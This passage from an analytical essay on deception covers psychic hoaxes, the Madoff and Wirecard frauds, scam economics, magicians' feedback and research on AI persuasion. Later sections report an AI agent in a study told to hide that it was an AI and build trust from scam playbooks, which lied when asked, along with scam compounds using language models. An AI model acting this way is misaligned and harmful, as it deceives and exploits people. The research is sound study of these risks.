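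Phillips also complains that sceptics and reporters dwelt on the early mistakes and ignored the controlled experiments, although scientists in every field make mistakes and correct them. He writes that he has a letter in which Randi said he felt no obligation to mention those experiments. Thalbourne, who according to Phillips was never deceived, felt that the hoax had unjustly damaged his reputation. Phillips thinks anyone who lies to honest people outside a theatre and then exposes them to ridicule owes an explanation.

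Phillips seems right about the reporting. The laboratory took advice and stopped getting results, which is better science than the popular story allows. Randi called the hoax an experiment, but it had no comparison group and he chose the laboratory himself, so we cannot infer from it how easily scientists in general are fooled. It is still one clear case of scientists being fooled.

The plan to explore first and add controls later is more debatable. It is reasonable if nobody relies on the early results. But it gives a cheat time to learn the experimenters' habits and lets the experimenters become attached to what they have seen. Phillips and Shafer presented their paper during this exploratory stage, though they worded it cautiously.

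### The Madoff examinations

Whereas Shaw and Edwards had to perform in front of the people they deceived, Bernard Madoff mainly had to produce paperwork. He ran a New York brokerage and claimed to make steady profits for investors by trading shares and options, but he was running a Ponzi scheme. After Madoff confessed in December 2008, H. David Kotz, the inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated why the agency had not caught him. In his August 2009 report, Kotz counted three examinations and two investigations between 1992 and 2008, none of which found the fraud. By the end, Madoff's customers believed they owned about $65 billion.

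Kotz found that the SEC had received six substantial complaints. The first, in 1992, concerned two accountants who collected money for Madoff and promised complete safety and remarkably steady returns. In 2003, a hedge fund manager complained that Madoff's returns did not fit his supposed strategy. In 2004, SEC examiners on a routine visit to another firm came across internal emails expressing similar doubts.

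The most detailed complaint about Bernard Madoff came from Harry Markopolos, a derivatives specialist in Boston, who sent versions of it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2000, 2001 and 2005. In the last version, he gave about thirty reasons for suspicion and said it was highly likely that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. One reason, which Markopolos could work out without any help from Madoff, was that too few options existed for Madoff's strategy.

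The examiners, by contrast, worked mostly from records that Madoff gave them. A team in Washington concentrated on *front-running* because that was its speciality. In front-running, a broker trades for himself ahead of his customers' orders. The team drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for independent trading data, but never sent it, on the grounds that the data would take too long to review. A second team, in New York, began a very similar examination without knowing about the first, and learned of it from Madoff.

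The New York examiners asked a financial institution what trades it had handled for certain funds during a particular period. Madoff claimed to clear trades through this institution, but it replied that there had been no activity in his account. The examiners did not follow up.

The best opportunity came in May 2006, when investigators questioned Madoff under oath. He gave them his firm's account number at the Depository Trust Company, which records holdings of most American shares. Madoff later told Kotz he had expected them to call the depository and expose the fraud. They never obtained its records. Kotz found that Madoff's statements once showed about $2.5 billion of shares in large American companies, when the depository's records showed less than $18 million of such shares in his firm's account. Examiners had looked at depository records in 1992, but they had accepted copies from Madoff.

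Madoff's firm managed the investments, carried out the supposed trades and kept custody of the shares. At most funds, a separate custodian would have sent its own statements. In its 2009 complaint against Madoff's deputy, Frank DiPascali, the SEC described fake trading records and depository reports. An examiner who asked Madoff for more documents might have received more fakes and still missed the fraud.

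Kotz also blamed inexperience. Several of the staff were new and knew little about Ponzi schemes, so the case doesn't show that the best examiners would have failed. Markopolos's knowledge of options plainly helped him, but he also applied it to market figures that Madoff could not alter, while the examiners were working from figures that Madoff had made up.

The SEC's examinations left some investors worse off than if there had been none. When potential clients hesitated, Madoff could use the failed examinations as a convincer, telling them that the SEC had already examined his firm and found nothing.

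### Wirecard's missing cash

Auditors' standard check for invented records is a *confirmation*, in which they ask a bank or customer directly about a balance and get the answer without the client handling it. The case of the German payments company Wirecard showed how people can undermine this procedure too.

Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in 2018. It reported large profits from partner firms that processed payments on its behalf, mainly in Asia, and claimed that trustees held the resulting cash in bank accounts. The accounting firm EY approved its accounts for about a decade. In June 2020, the Financial Times reported that for three years EY had not checked directly with a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to keep up to €1 billion. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself.

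By then the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. That June both banks told EY that the documents about the accounts were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. EY refused to approve the accounts. Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist and filed for insolvency a few days later.

EY called the affair an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and argued that even the most robust audit might not uncover a fraud based on collusion. The argument has some merit. One of the Philippine banks said that one of its employees appeared to have falsified a certificate, so even a genuine bank officer's signature would not have been enough. But collusion does not explain why EY failed to write to the Singapore bank. In 2023 the German audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties, fined it €500,000 and barred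 it for two years from taking on new audits of listed and other public-interest companies.

Financial Times journalists had published doubts about Wirecard for years. Germany's financial regulator responded in 2019 by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. Like some of the SEC's staff, the regulator gave more weight to the suspect's standing than to the critics'.

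### Who controls the evidence

In all four cases, the suspect either set the conditions of the test or supplied the evidence. Davey decided when the slate went under the table, Shaw and Edwards handled the spoons, and Madoff and Wirecard provided the documents. The people checking them were often diligent but checked the wrong things.

More diligence would not have helped much, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 investment managers are frauds, and an examiner reviews the records each manager provides. Because of clerical errors, 1% of the honest managers fail. The frauds forge their records well, so only 5% of them fail. Of the 986 managers who pass, 95 are frauds, or 9.6%, hardly lower than the original 10%. A second review of the same records would catch few of the remaining frauds, since a forger who has satisfied one reader will probably satisfy the next.

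Suppose the examiner asks the depository instead, and only 2% of the frauds can arrange a false reply. If the honest managers pass as often as before, 893 managers pass and two of them are frauds, about one in 450. The examiner needs no more skill than before, and possibly less, because the improvement comes entirely from asking someone whose answer a fraud can rarely control.

Expertise protects against deception in some situations. An expert may know which result would be impossible for an honest manager, as Markopolos did, or which step in a séance to watch, as Hodgson did. Expertise gives little protection when the suspect knows what the expert will examine and can prepare it. It can also do harm if it makes the expert too confident to ask for help, or if other people stop checking because an expert has already done so.

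### Protocols that took control away

For many years, Randi offered $10,000 to anyone who could demonstrate a psychic power, under rules he describes in *Skeptical Inquirer* (1982). The challenge is based on an agreement made before the test, in which Randi and the claimant settle the conditions, exactly what the claimant will do, and who will judge the result if it needs judging. Randi also hands the cheque to an impartial person before the test, who gives it to the claimant or returns it to Randi afterwards.

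These rules stop a performer from deciding what counts as success after seeing the result, which is how the magician's choice works. They also stop Randi from finding an excuse not to pay the claimant. But the two sides have to negotiate the rules first, which can take longer than the test and may fail. A failed test refutes only the claim they agreed on.

With sealed materials, observers don't have to watch every second, which Davey's sitters could not do. Eleanor Sidgwick, who investigated Eglinton for the Society for Psychical Research, pointed out that he had failed in every experiment that seemed to exclude trickery without requiring continuous observation. But a seal works only if the suspect can't undo it. Davey got into a locked slate, and the staples in St. Louis barely slowed Shaw and Edwards down. Good seals also take time, and an independent person has to prepare, mark and guard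 the materials.

A conjuror can point out weaknesses that scientists miss, preferably before the experiment, since a witness's account may omit whatever mattered. Randi's record is good evidence for this. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *James Randi*, in 1986 he and others took a radio scanner to a meeting held by the faith healer Peter Popoff, who seemed to know private facts about members of his audience. They picked up Popoff's wife reading him the information through an earpiece, which a scientist could have missed even after weeks of watching him from the front row.

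The sociologist Harry Collins, whose 1983 article is in *The Project Alpha Papers*, thought that requiring a conjuror at every experiment would hinder research too much. He suggested that researchers publish a strict protocol and challenge conjurors to produce the effect under it. This burdens research less and lets many specialists try, which matters because Davey and Kellar's experience shows that one conjuror may not know the right trick. But conjurors have little reason to reveal a good method, and if none takes up the challenge, the protocol may still allow trickery.

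The equivalent safeguard for financial records is confirmation from third parties. The auditor has to find the bank's address himself, because a suspect who supplies the contact details can also choose who answers. Where a single employee might take a bribe, it helps to check the same fact with a second source, such as the bank's head office or a central depository. The work is slow and can offend an important client. The auditor also has to act on the answer, which the New York examiners failed to do.

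### Whether strict controls hide real effects

C. C. Massey, who believed in Eglinton's slate-writing, explained failed tests by suggesting that the phenomena might need the sitter's psychical co-operation. He thought a sitter could co-operate and still keep a scientific watch. Hodgson doubted this, because a sitter who gives part of his attention to co-operating has less left for watching. His own experience as a co-operative sitter supported his doubt.

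The pharmacologist Louis Lasagna defended the St. Louis laboratory on more general grounds in 1984, writing that he would "rather err occasionally than miss a real live miracle". This preference is reasonable at the start of an investigation, when a mistake wastes a few weeks of work, but less so when other people will rely on the result or the claimant profits from the mistake.

The objection is hard to dismiss outright, because a shy power and a trick would both fail under strict controls. Randi's rules partly address this by requiring the claimant to agree beforehand that he can perform under the test conditions. With water diviners, he could go further by first letting them work over a pipe that they knew had water flowing through it. If they were satisfied that their rods responded normally, the apparatus and the sceptics in the room had evidently not suppressed the power. The real test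 kept the same conditions, except that the diviners didn't know where the water was.

The objection barely applies to finance. Any shares Madoff owned would have stayed in the depository's records however suspicious the examiner was. An outside check could not make an honest manager's assets disappear, though it could delay him, embarrass him or expose an innocent clerical error.

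## How deceivers select victims and refine their methods

Madoff and Wirecard had to satisfy whichever examiner or auditor turned up, but most swindlers can choose whom they try to deceive. It is usually easier to find a more trusting person than to win over a sceptic, though the search wastes effort on people who never pay. Swindlers can also vary their methods and keep whatever works best, provided they can tell which version worked.

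### Why some scam emails are hard to believe

In the best-known email scam, a stranger claims to have a fortune trapped in Nigeria and asks for help getting it out. The victim then has to pay one fee after another. The story is so well known that most recipients delete it or laugh at it. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a Microsoft Research paper, Herley (2012) reports that 51% of the emails on a website that catalogues such scams named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named another West African country. Since the scammers make up the story, they could easily set it somewhere else, such as Switzerland.

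Herley argues that an unbelievable email saves the scammer work by putting off nearly everyone except the most gullible. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but everyone who answers takes up the scammer's time, and he earns nothing from people who see through the scam halfway or refuse at the last step. A more plausible email would probably bring extra answers, some from people who would eventually pay but most from people who would not.

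Herley treats the scammer's choice of whom to approach as a classification problem. Suppose the scammer could approach *N* people, and a share *d* of them are *viable*, meaning that he would get money from them if he tried. Each attempt on a viable person brings him a net gain *G*, and each attempt on anyone else loses him *C*. He cannot see who is viable, so he relies on clues, such as where a person lives or whether they answered an absurd email, and approaches everyone who looks promising enough.

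The hit rate *t* is the share of viable people he approaches, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of the others he approaches. His profit is

*N*[*dtG* − (1 − *d*)*fC*].

If he lowers his standards a little, the hit rate rises by a small amount Δ*t* and the false-alarm rate by Δ*f*. The change brings in *NdG*Δ*t* and costs *N*(1 − *d*)*C*Δ*f*, so it pays as long as the first amount is larger. Since he starts with the most promising people, each further step adds fewer viable people for every wasted attempt. He should stop where the two amounts are equal, which is where

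Δ*t*/Δ*f* = [(1 − *d*)/*d*] × (*C*/*G*).

For very small steps, the left side is d*t*/d*f*, the slope of the hit rate plotted against the false-alarm rate. The scammer should approach only the most likely victims when the right side is large, but can approach more people when it is small, even if most of them won't fall for the scam.

### What a cheaper conversation changes

Suppose one person in 10,000 is viable, a success brings in $2,000, and each failed attempt costs $20 in labour. The best cut-off then has a slope of 9,999 × 0.01, or about 100. If the cost of a failed attempt falls to $0.20, the slope falls to about 1.

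The number of people worth approaching depends on how well the scammer can rank them. In Herley's main example, he can tell a randomly chosen viable person from a randomly chosen other person 90% of the time. Applied to a million people, of whom 100 are viable, the hit rates and false-alarm rates from that example give these results:

| | A failed attempt costs $20 | A failed attempt costs $0.20 |
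|---|---|---|
| Slope at the best cut-off | About 100 | About 1 |
| Viable people approached, of 100 | 5 | 82 |
| Other people approached, of 999,900 | 290 | 182,000 |
| Profit | $4,600 | $127,000 |

The scammer whose conversations are cheap approaches about 600 times as many people and finds 16 times as many victims, even though people are no more gullible. If each failed attempt cost him $20, approaching that many people would lose him about $3.5 million. The example assumes that a cheap conversation persuades people as well as an expensive one, and that other scammers don't reach the same victims first. Either assumption could be wrong, but cheaper conversations would still lead to more victims unless the assumptions were badly wrong.

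High costs to scammers protect many people who would fall for a scam. In another of Herley's examples, a success gains the scammer nine times what a failure costs. If one person in ten would fall for the scam, the best strategy catches about 8% of the population. If one in a hundred would, it catches 0.34%, which is 24 times fewer. The number drops this much because there are fewer victims to find and the scammer has to be choosier about whom he approaches.

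Variety protects people for the same reason. Suppose a scammer's best strategy reaches 34% of the viable victims in one large group. If that group consisted of 20 equal parts, each vulnerable only to its own kind of scam, he would reach about 2% of them.

A scammer who is short of money has to be more careful still. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and each failure costs $20, a scammer who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all before he finds a victim. He also can't easily learn to choose better, because he needs many examples of viable victims to recognize them, but can't afford to find those examples until he can recognize them. Herley calls this a Catch-22. In Herley's example of overconfidence, a scammer who overestimates the number of viable victims, the gain from each and his own skill at spotting them brings in about 6,900 times less than he expects for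 the same outlay.

Both problems become much smaller if each failure costs $0.20. The same $10,000 would pay for about 50,000 attempts and, at one success in a thousand, find around 50 victims. Their replies would then help the scammer recognize other likely victims.

Herley also suggests a defence: adding people who look viable but will never pay. Volunteers called scam-baiters already do this by hand, luring scammers into long, useless conversations. The effect could be large, since in one of his examples a tenfold fall in the share of viable people cuts the number of victims 45-fold. But scam-baiting does less harm when a conversation costs the scammer twenty cents.

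### Whether scammers really filter this way

Herley shows that an implausible email could be profitable, but not that scammers use one for that reason. The commentary *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he has no data on success rates. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian emails and earn little, while a few better-funded scammers do well with other stories. Copying the old format costs a beginner almost nothing, whereas setting up a convincing base in another country takes money.

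Both explanations could be partly right. The filter can spread without scammers working out a formula, as long as those who use the story waste less time and stay in business. A scammer who prospers should keep the story if it is a useful filter, but replace it if its only merit is that it is cheap. Records of who paid whom could settle the question, but scammers have no reason to publish them.

The romance-baiting compounds are well funded, and they open with a friendly wrong-number text rather than an absurd story. This fits the commentary's explanation slightly better, although the compounds filter people too, just later.

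After a worker's first questions, the team decides whether to continue with a target. According to Gressel and colleagues, operators look for people who have money, are lonely and are eager to talk. They drop those who seldom reply, keep expressing doubts or do not warm to the worker. The Nigerian scammer uses an unbelievable email to screen out unpromising targets, but these operators screen people through conversation, so their opening message can be as plausible as they like.

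The operators filter targets because the next stage takes weeks of a worker's time. A target can therefore escape without recognizing the scam, by being too much trouble, but this protection depends on the cost of the worker. Some compounds have begun to experiment with language models that draft replies to several victims at once, so that one worker can handle more of them. Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders the researchers asked about AI reported such experiments. Using these models lowers *C* in Herley's formula, so a doubtful target who was once not worth the effort may become worth pursuing.

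### How magicians judge their own tricks

Swindlers can measure their success by the money they take, but magicians have less to go on, because an audience may applaud a trick it has seen through. Kuhn, Pailhès and Cole (2025), in *Expertise in magicians*, surveyed 197 magicians with an average of 26.5 years' experience about how often they used each of nine ways of evaluating their performances.

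Watching the audience's reactions was the magicians' most common way of getting feedback, by a clear margin. Asking a non-magician came next, followed by asking another magician and practising in front of a mirror. The magicians rarely used questionnaires or focus groups. They were fairly satisfied with how they used feedback, with a rating of 0.79 on a scale from −2 to +2.

A magician can hear a spectator gasp and see which card she picks up, but he cannot see what she believes about the method or whether a different version would have impressed her more. A spectator who notices the secret move and politely says nothing looks much like one who missed it.

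### The claim that magicians know more than scientists

Some scientists have made strong claims about what magicians learn in this way. In 2008, Macknik and colleagues, who included the magicians James Randi and Teller, wrote that in some cases the magician's knowledge "is superior to that of the neuroscientist". Otero-Millan and colleagues wrote in 2011 that a magician's intuitive understanding of a spectator's mindset can surpass a cognitive scientist's. Kuhn and colleagues use the term *insight hypothesis* for the idea that performing gives magicians special insight into human cognition.

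Magicians had a rule against repeating a trick long before psychologists measured how much repetition helps viewers see how it is done, and the rule is right for tricks that depend on attention. A card trick published by 1905 relied on change blindness, which entered the scientific literature on vision about 90 years later. Every working magician has also tried his ideas on more strangers than most experiments include.

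But the rule against repetition does not hold for tricks based on amodal completion. Researchers have tested what magicians know by asking them to predict how spectators will behave and comparing the predictions with measured behavior.

In the placement force, a spectator tends to take the card in the easiest position. Kuhn and colleagues report that magicians predicted its success rate with remarkable accuracy, probably because they had often seen it succeed and fail. Pailhès and Kuhn asked magicians what makes the criss-cross force work, in which the spectator receives the original top card instead of the one she cut to. The magicians thought the most important factor was the delay between the deceptive move and the moment she takes the card, but the researchers tested this and found that the delay made no difference.

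Finding out whether a trick works takes different evidence from finding out which parts of it matter. A magician can keep a rough count of how often the placement force succeeds. To find out whether the delay matters in the criss-cross force, he would have to leave it out sometimes and compare the results. If he always includes the delay, and the trick always works, he has no reason to doubt that the delay helps. Ray Hyman came to believe in palmistry in much the same way.

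### What impresses an audience

Kuhn and colleagues tested another forecast in their survey. They asked the magicians to rate how impressed a spectator would be by six versions of a trick in which she thinks of a number and the magician reads her mind. In five versions she chooses a number from 1 to 4, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and in the sixth she can choose any number.

The magicians expected a spectator to be much more impressed as the odds of a lucky guess fell. But in an earlier experiment, people who watched films of the trick were almost as impressed by the easy versions as by the hard ones. The magicians underestimated the effect for ranges up to 4 and 10, were about right for 100, and overestimated it for larger ranges. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that magicians think of the trick as a matter of probability, whereas spectators assume that the magician has some other way of finding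 the number, so the odds against a correct guess matter little to them.

The comparison is imperfect because the magicians rated all the versions together, which may have encouraged them to spread out their answers, and because they imagined a live trick while the viewers watched a film. Still, the magicians were wrong about both ends of the range, and by a wide margin at the easy end.

In the same survey, the magicians were more successful at estimating how familiar laypeople are with 14 secret methods. Their estimates differed significantly from laypeople's own answers for only two. They underestimated how many people know about invisible thread. They also seemed to underestimate familiarity with memorized cards, but Kuhn and colleagues think laypeople took the term to mean something else, such as counting cards in a casino. The magicians were less accurate about what people enjoy, overestimating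 the popularity of parlour magic and underestimating that of stage acts based on sleight of hand.

Wincza and Kuhn (2025), in *Challenging Magicians' Intuitive Insights*, took two beliefs that are common among magicians and tested them with live performances. The first is that naming any card feels freer to a spectator than picking one from a deck. The second is that magic is more impressive when it happens in the spectator's own hand. The 201 magicians in their survey mostly endorsed the second belief, with an average rating of 1.45 on a scale from −2 to +2. (They closely match the magicians in the other survey in age and experience, so many of them were probably the same people.)

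The experimenters performed for 134 people, mostly students, in groups of two to five. In the first trick, one person either named a card or took one from a shuffled deck, and the magician then revealed the same card face down in another deck. Those who saw somebody name a card rated the freedom of the choice at 78 out of 100, while those who saw somebody take one rated it at 91. People also thought the magician was more likely to have influenced the choice when the card was named, although magicians know how hard it is to control what somebody names. Wincza and Kuhn suggest that spectators may think magicians can interfere with their minds, and so trust physical choices more than mental ones.

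In the second trick, two cards changed places. One was either between the spectator's hands or under a card box on the table. The location made no significant difference to how impossible, amazing or enjoyable people found the trick. But with about 67 people in each condition, the experiment had less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than half a standard deviation. It could easily have missed a small advantage for the hand, although the magicians seem to have expected a large one.

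Wincza and Kuhn contradict themselves on a third belief, that taking part makes a trick more enjoyable. They write in the abstract that it did not increase enjoyment, but in the discussion that it did. In both experiments, enjoyment did not differ to a statistically significant degree between those who took part and those who watched.

Kuhn and colleagues reject the insight hypothesis because of such results. They have good grounds for doubting magicians' explanations, but we don't know whether scientists would predict any better, because nobody in these studies asked psychologists to make the same forecasts. In one informal case, the psychologists Wincza and Kuhn predicted before their second experiment that magic in the spectator's hand would produce stronger emotions. They made the same mistake as the magicians, but had the advantage of then testing their prediction.

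### How many performances a comparison takes

Suppose a trick fools 60% of spectators, and a magician thinks of a change that would raise this to 65%. He could test the change by performing each version many times and comparing their success rates.

Chance will make both rates vary. If he performs each version *n* times, the standard error of the difference between the rates, a measure of how far it typically strays by luck, is

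√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35)/*n*].

Researchers usually want at most a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To meet both standards, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. Here the difference is 0.05, so *n* is about 1,470, and the magician needs about 2,940 performances in all. At ten a week, he would finish in a little under six years, if he changed nothing else and recorded every result.

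Magicians don't perform two versions of a trick enough times to compare them reliably, so luck often decides which one seems better. If a magician performs each version 100 times, the worse one does at least as well as the better one about a quarter of the time. With 20 performances of each, that happens more than 40% of the time. He may also mainly remember the successes of the version he prefers, and more performances wouldn't correct that.

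Large improvements are much easier to detect. By the same standards, detecting a change that raises the success rate from 40% to 80% takes only about 23 performances of each version. A single rate is also easier to estimate than a small difference between two. After 200 performances of the placement force, a magician who kept count would usually know its success rate to within about seven percentage points.

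This may explain much of the pattern in magicians' knowledge. A performer can learn by trial and error that a trick works and that a bad angle ruins it, but he has little chance of discovering which of two phrases is slightly better or whether a pause helps. Over a career, he may collect many small refinements that seem to come from experience but are only the result of luck.

### How methods survive their inventors

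Each magician can run only a few trials, but can build on what others have found. Magic has few schools and hardly any textbooks that teach the subject systematically. Kuhn and colleagues report that magicians learn instead from mentors, conventions, lectures, journals and many books on how to perform individual tricks. Beginners can therefore start with a method that has already worked for others and use their own performances to adapt it.

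Secrecy keeps a method useful by limiting what audiences know about it. Magicians often avoid hiding small objects in their sleeves, for example, because the public has heard of the technique. Wincza and Kuhn left the method of their first trick out of their paper out of respect for the magicians' code. They told researchers who wanted to repeat the experiment to write to them or look for the trick in a magic shop. Anyone willing to pay can learn many secrets this way, so the code mainly stops people from learning them by accident.

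Secrecy also hurts magicians, because fewer outsiders can notice their mistakes. Beginners usually learn a complete routine from a book or a mentor, and those who copy it faithfully copy its useless parts too. The pause in the criss-cross force could survive this way for generations, because it does no harm and a student who left it out would be ignoring the advice of everyone who performs the trick well.

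Scam compounds record their methods in playbooks, with instructions for keeping up a persona, guiding a conversation and answering objections. A survivor from Myanmar told Gressel and colleagues that workers could copy and paste the dialogue, though they also had long training in how to give a target "emotional value". A script lets a frightened newcomer who has never deceived anyone use methods that more skilled people worked out, so the operation needs less individual talent than a magic act or the big con Maurer described.

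Senior staff refine these scripts. In some compounds, managers also distribute libraries of prompts that have worked well, such as one that asks a language model for a translation in a warm and affectionate tone. Herley assumed that a scammer would learn only from his own attempts, because criminals who compete for the same victims have no reason to share what they know. That assumption is weaker here, because a compound with hundreds of workers can collect the results of all their attempts without telling its rivals anything.

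A large scam operation could collect far more results than a magician. In the division of about 300 people described earlier, some 260 worked on finding targets and winning their trust. If each of them tried one of two approaches on 12 people, the managers would have more than 3,100 results, enough to tell a 60% success rate from 65%. It is unclear whether managers run such comparisons. Without a controlled test, a collection of instructions that worked can include some that succeeded by luck, just as a magician's notebook can. The training in Myanmar also covered the Enneagram, a popular system of nine personality types, which may have helped no more than the magicians' pause did.

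Even a large scam compound would struggle to measure small improvements in rare events. If 1% of people respond to one opening message and 1.1% to another, detecting the difference reliably takes about 163,000 messages of each. Messages are cheap enough to make that possible. But replies come within hours or days, while money comes weeks later and from far fewer people. An operator who keeps whichever message gets the most replies may therefore choose the wrong one, because by Herley's reasoning the extra replies could come mostly from people who will never pay.

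## What automated search and AI persuasion have found

A magician may need thousands of performances to find out whether a small change improves a trick, and a scam compound has to wait weeks to see who pays. A computer can avoid these delays by testing changes on a simulated person. In *automated search*, the optimizer is a program that may find exploits no human deceiver has thought of. Most research on AI persuasion instead measures how well an AI system carries out methods that people already use, such as making friends by text message or backing an argument with facts.

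### An adversary that practised on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a program called the adversary to steer simulated people and then tried it on real ones. In one task, a player repeatedly picks the left or right square on a screen, and a smiling or sad face shows whether the choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square would give a reward. It tries to make the player favour one square, the target, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it cannot simply put more rewards on the target.

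The researchers trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people who had played the game without this adversary, until it could predict a player's next choice from earlier choices and rewards. Then they froze the network and had the adversary play against it, rewarding the adversary whenever the simulated player picked the target. They could not have trained the adversary on live players, because it needed far more games than people could play in a reasonable time.

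Finally, the adversary played against 157 new people recruited online. During each game, the network used the player's choices to update its prediction, and the adversary used that prediction to place the next rewards. On average, people chose the target on 70% of trials, compared with the 50% one might expect when both squares have the same number of rewards. The simulated player had chosen it on 76.4%.

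The adversary tended to time rewards on both squares for when the player was likely to pick the target, so players saw many of the target's rewards and missed most of the others. If it had predicted every choice correctly, it could have shown a player all 25 rewards on the target and none on the other square. An inspector who counted the rewards afterwards would still find 25 on each square and might well conclude that the game was fair.

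A street monte dealer exploits his control of the game in a similar way, by accepting only bets that will lose. But nobody wrote the timing tactic into the program. The same procedure also worked against a standard learning algorithm, steering it to the target on 73.4% of trials. The researchers had not told the program which algorithm it was facing; it needed only feedback on what worked.

Dezfouli and colleagues also succeeded with two other tasks. In one, people press a button when they see a certain symbol and hold back when they see another, and the adversary arranged the symbols to make people commit more errors. In the other, a player repeatedly decides how much money to entrust to a partner, who then decides how much to return. One adversary played the partner to earn as much as possible. Another aimed for an even split, so the technique can also serve a benign goal.

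These games are very different from ordinary decisions. The player in the first game has two options and learns about them only from the adversary, whereas somebody choosing a pension can ask a friend. An adversary that practises on a model may also learn to exploit quirks of the model that people do not share. That could account for part of the drop from 76.4% to 70%, though Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the new players may also have differed from those who supplied the original data.

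Later work is closer to practical decisions. Researchers modelled how people combine an AI system's recommendation with the explanation attached to it, then altered the explanations to push people towards a chosen answer. The altered explanations influenced people, who often noticed nothing wrong with them. *Position* (2025), a paper on decisions that people and AI systems make together, argues that tests of such systems should include the human's weaknesses. It also presents an attack that exploits the timing of events in a sequence of actions.

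### Computer-designed tricks and illusions

In 2014 the computer scientists Howard Williams and Peter McOwan described two magic tricks that a computer had helped to design. One is a jigsaw showing a set of shapes. When the magician takes it apart and puts it together differently, some of the shapes disappear. The remaining shapes are all slightly bigger because they contain the missing material. If one of twelve equal bars disappears, for example, the other eleven each become only about 9% longer.

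The designer has to decide how many pieces and shapes to use and how much each shape can grow before people notice. These choices affect one another, so a program that can try many combinations has an advantage over a person cutting pieces by hand. In the other trick, the magician identifies a card from a few harmless-looking answers, and the computer searched for a deck order that would let him ask fewer questions.

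People had supplied the principles of both tricks, and the program improved the settings. The search could be only as good as what psychologists already knew about perception.

Neural networks have also helped produce new illusions. Eiji Watanabe and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frame of a video and found that it predicted movement in a still picture that people see as rotating. Lana Sinapayen and Watanabe then wrote a program that generated still patterns, kept those in which such a network predicted movement, and varied them further. People see movement in some of the resulting patterns. Images altered to make a computer misclassify them can also sway human viewers slightly, so people share at least some of the weaknesses found in machines.

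In all these cases the program had an easily applied stand-in for a human judge, whether a model of people's choices, a rule about perception or a network that predicts video. Search should work best where the stand-in is accurate. A stand-in is harder to build for a conversation, because a person can say anything, and the main experiments on AI persuasion did not use one.

### An AI partner with a scammer's plan

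Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed insiders from scam compounds, also tested whether an AI system could build trust. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online and would involve chatting with two people on WhatsApp for a week. One of the two was actually an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept to friendship. The agent had instructions to hide that it was an AI, and its software delayed replies and added small mistakes so that it would text like a person.

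Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. On a combined questionnaire score, they trusted the AI partner significantly more than the human one (p = 0.007). They felt more emotional trust in the AI partner and more connection with it. It also scored higher for reliability and on a scale of trust in online communication, but those two differences were not statistically significant.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. The AI partner persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human partner 18% (about four). Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but whether it is depends on how many people installed both apps. An exact test for paired answers gives p = 0.03 if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, but 0.07 or more if any of them did not. The two partners also recommended different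 apps, the human a puzzle and the AI a productivity tool, so some participants may have preferred one of them.

The human partners were a modest standard to beat because they were recruits from the lead author's university with six hours of training, who did the chatting as part of their regular work. Real operators have months of practice, and many work under threat of violence. Gressel and colleagues reasonably think a real operation would do better. The gap between these recruits and professional scammers may resemble the one between the novice and the expert at the French drop.

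The AI partner's main advantage may have been the attention it gave people. Most participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and several described it as caring and pleasant company. One called it "a very good listener". A human operator who is tired, or has a dozen other chats open, would struggle to give each person as much.

Some participants briefly suspected an AI. One asked the partner whether he was using AI to answer, and believed him when he said that he was typing between work projects. When the researchers later revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret oddities once they know the answer. But guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, and hindsight alone would not lead people to the right partner, so there must have been clues that the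 participants had noticed and explained away or had not thought to look for.

It is unclear how far the result extends to fraud. The volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the AI never had to win the attention of a stranger who could ignore it. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending one's savings. The AI agent found no new exploit, because people had written its plan. But it could change the cost of a conversation, which in Herley's analysis determines how many people are worth approaching. Commercial content filters offered little protection, because messages that build trust look like ordinary friendly conversation.

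### AI against expert persuaders

A much larger project compared AI systems with people who had proven skill at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Nobody learned whether their partner was a person.

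To find strong human persuaders, the researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they thought they could argue best and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The human side also included a team of professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. The best performers among these groups could win up to £1,000.

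| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

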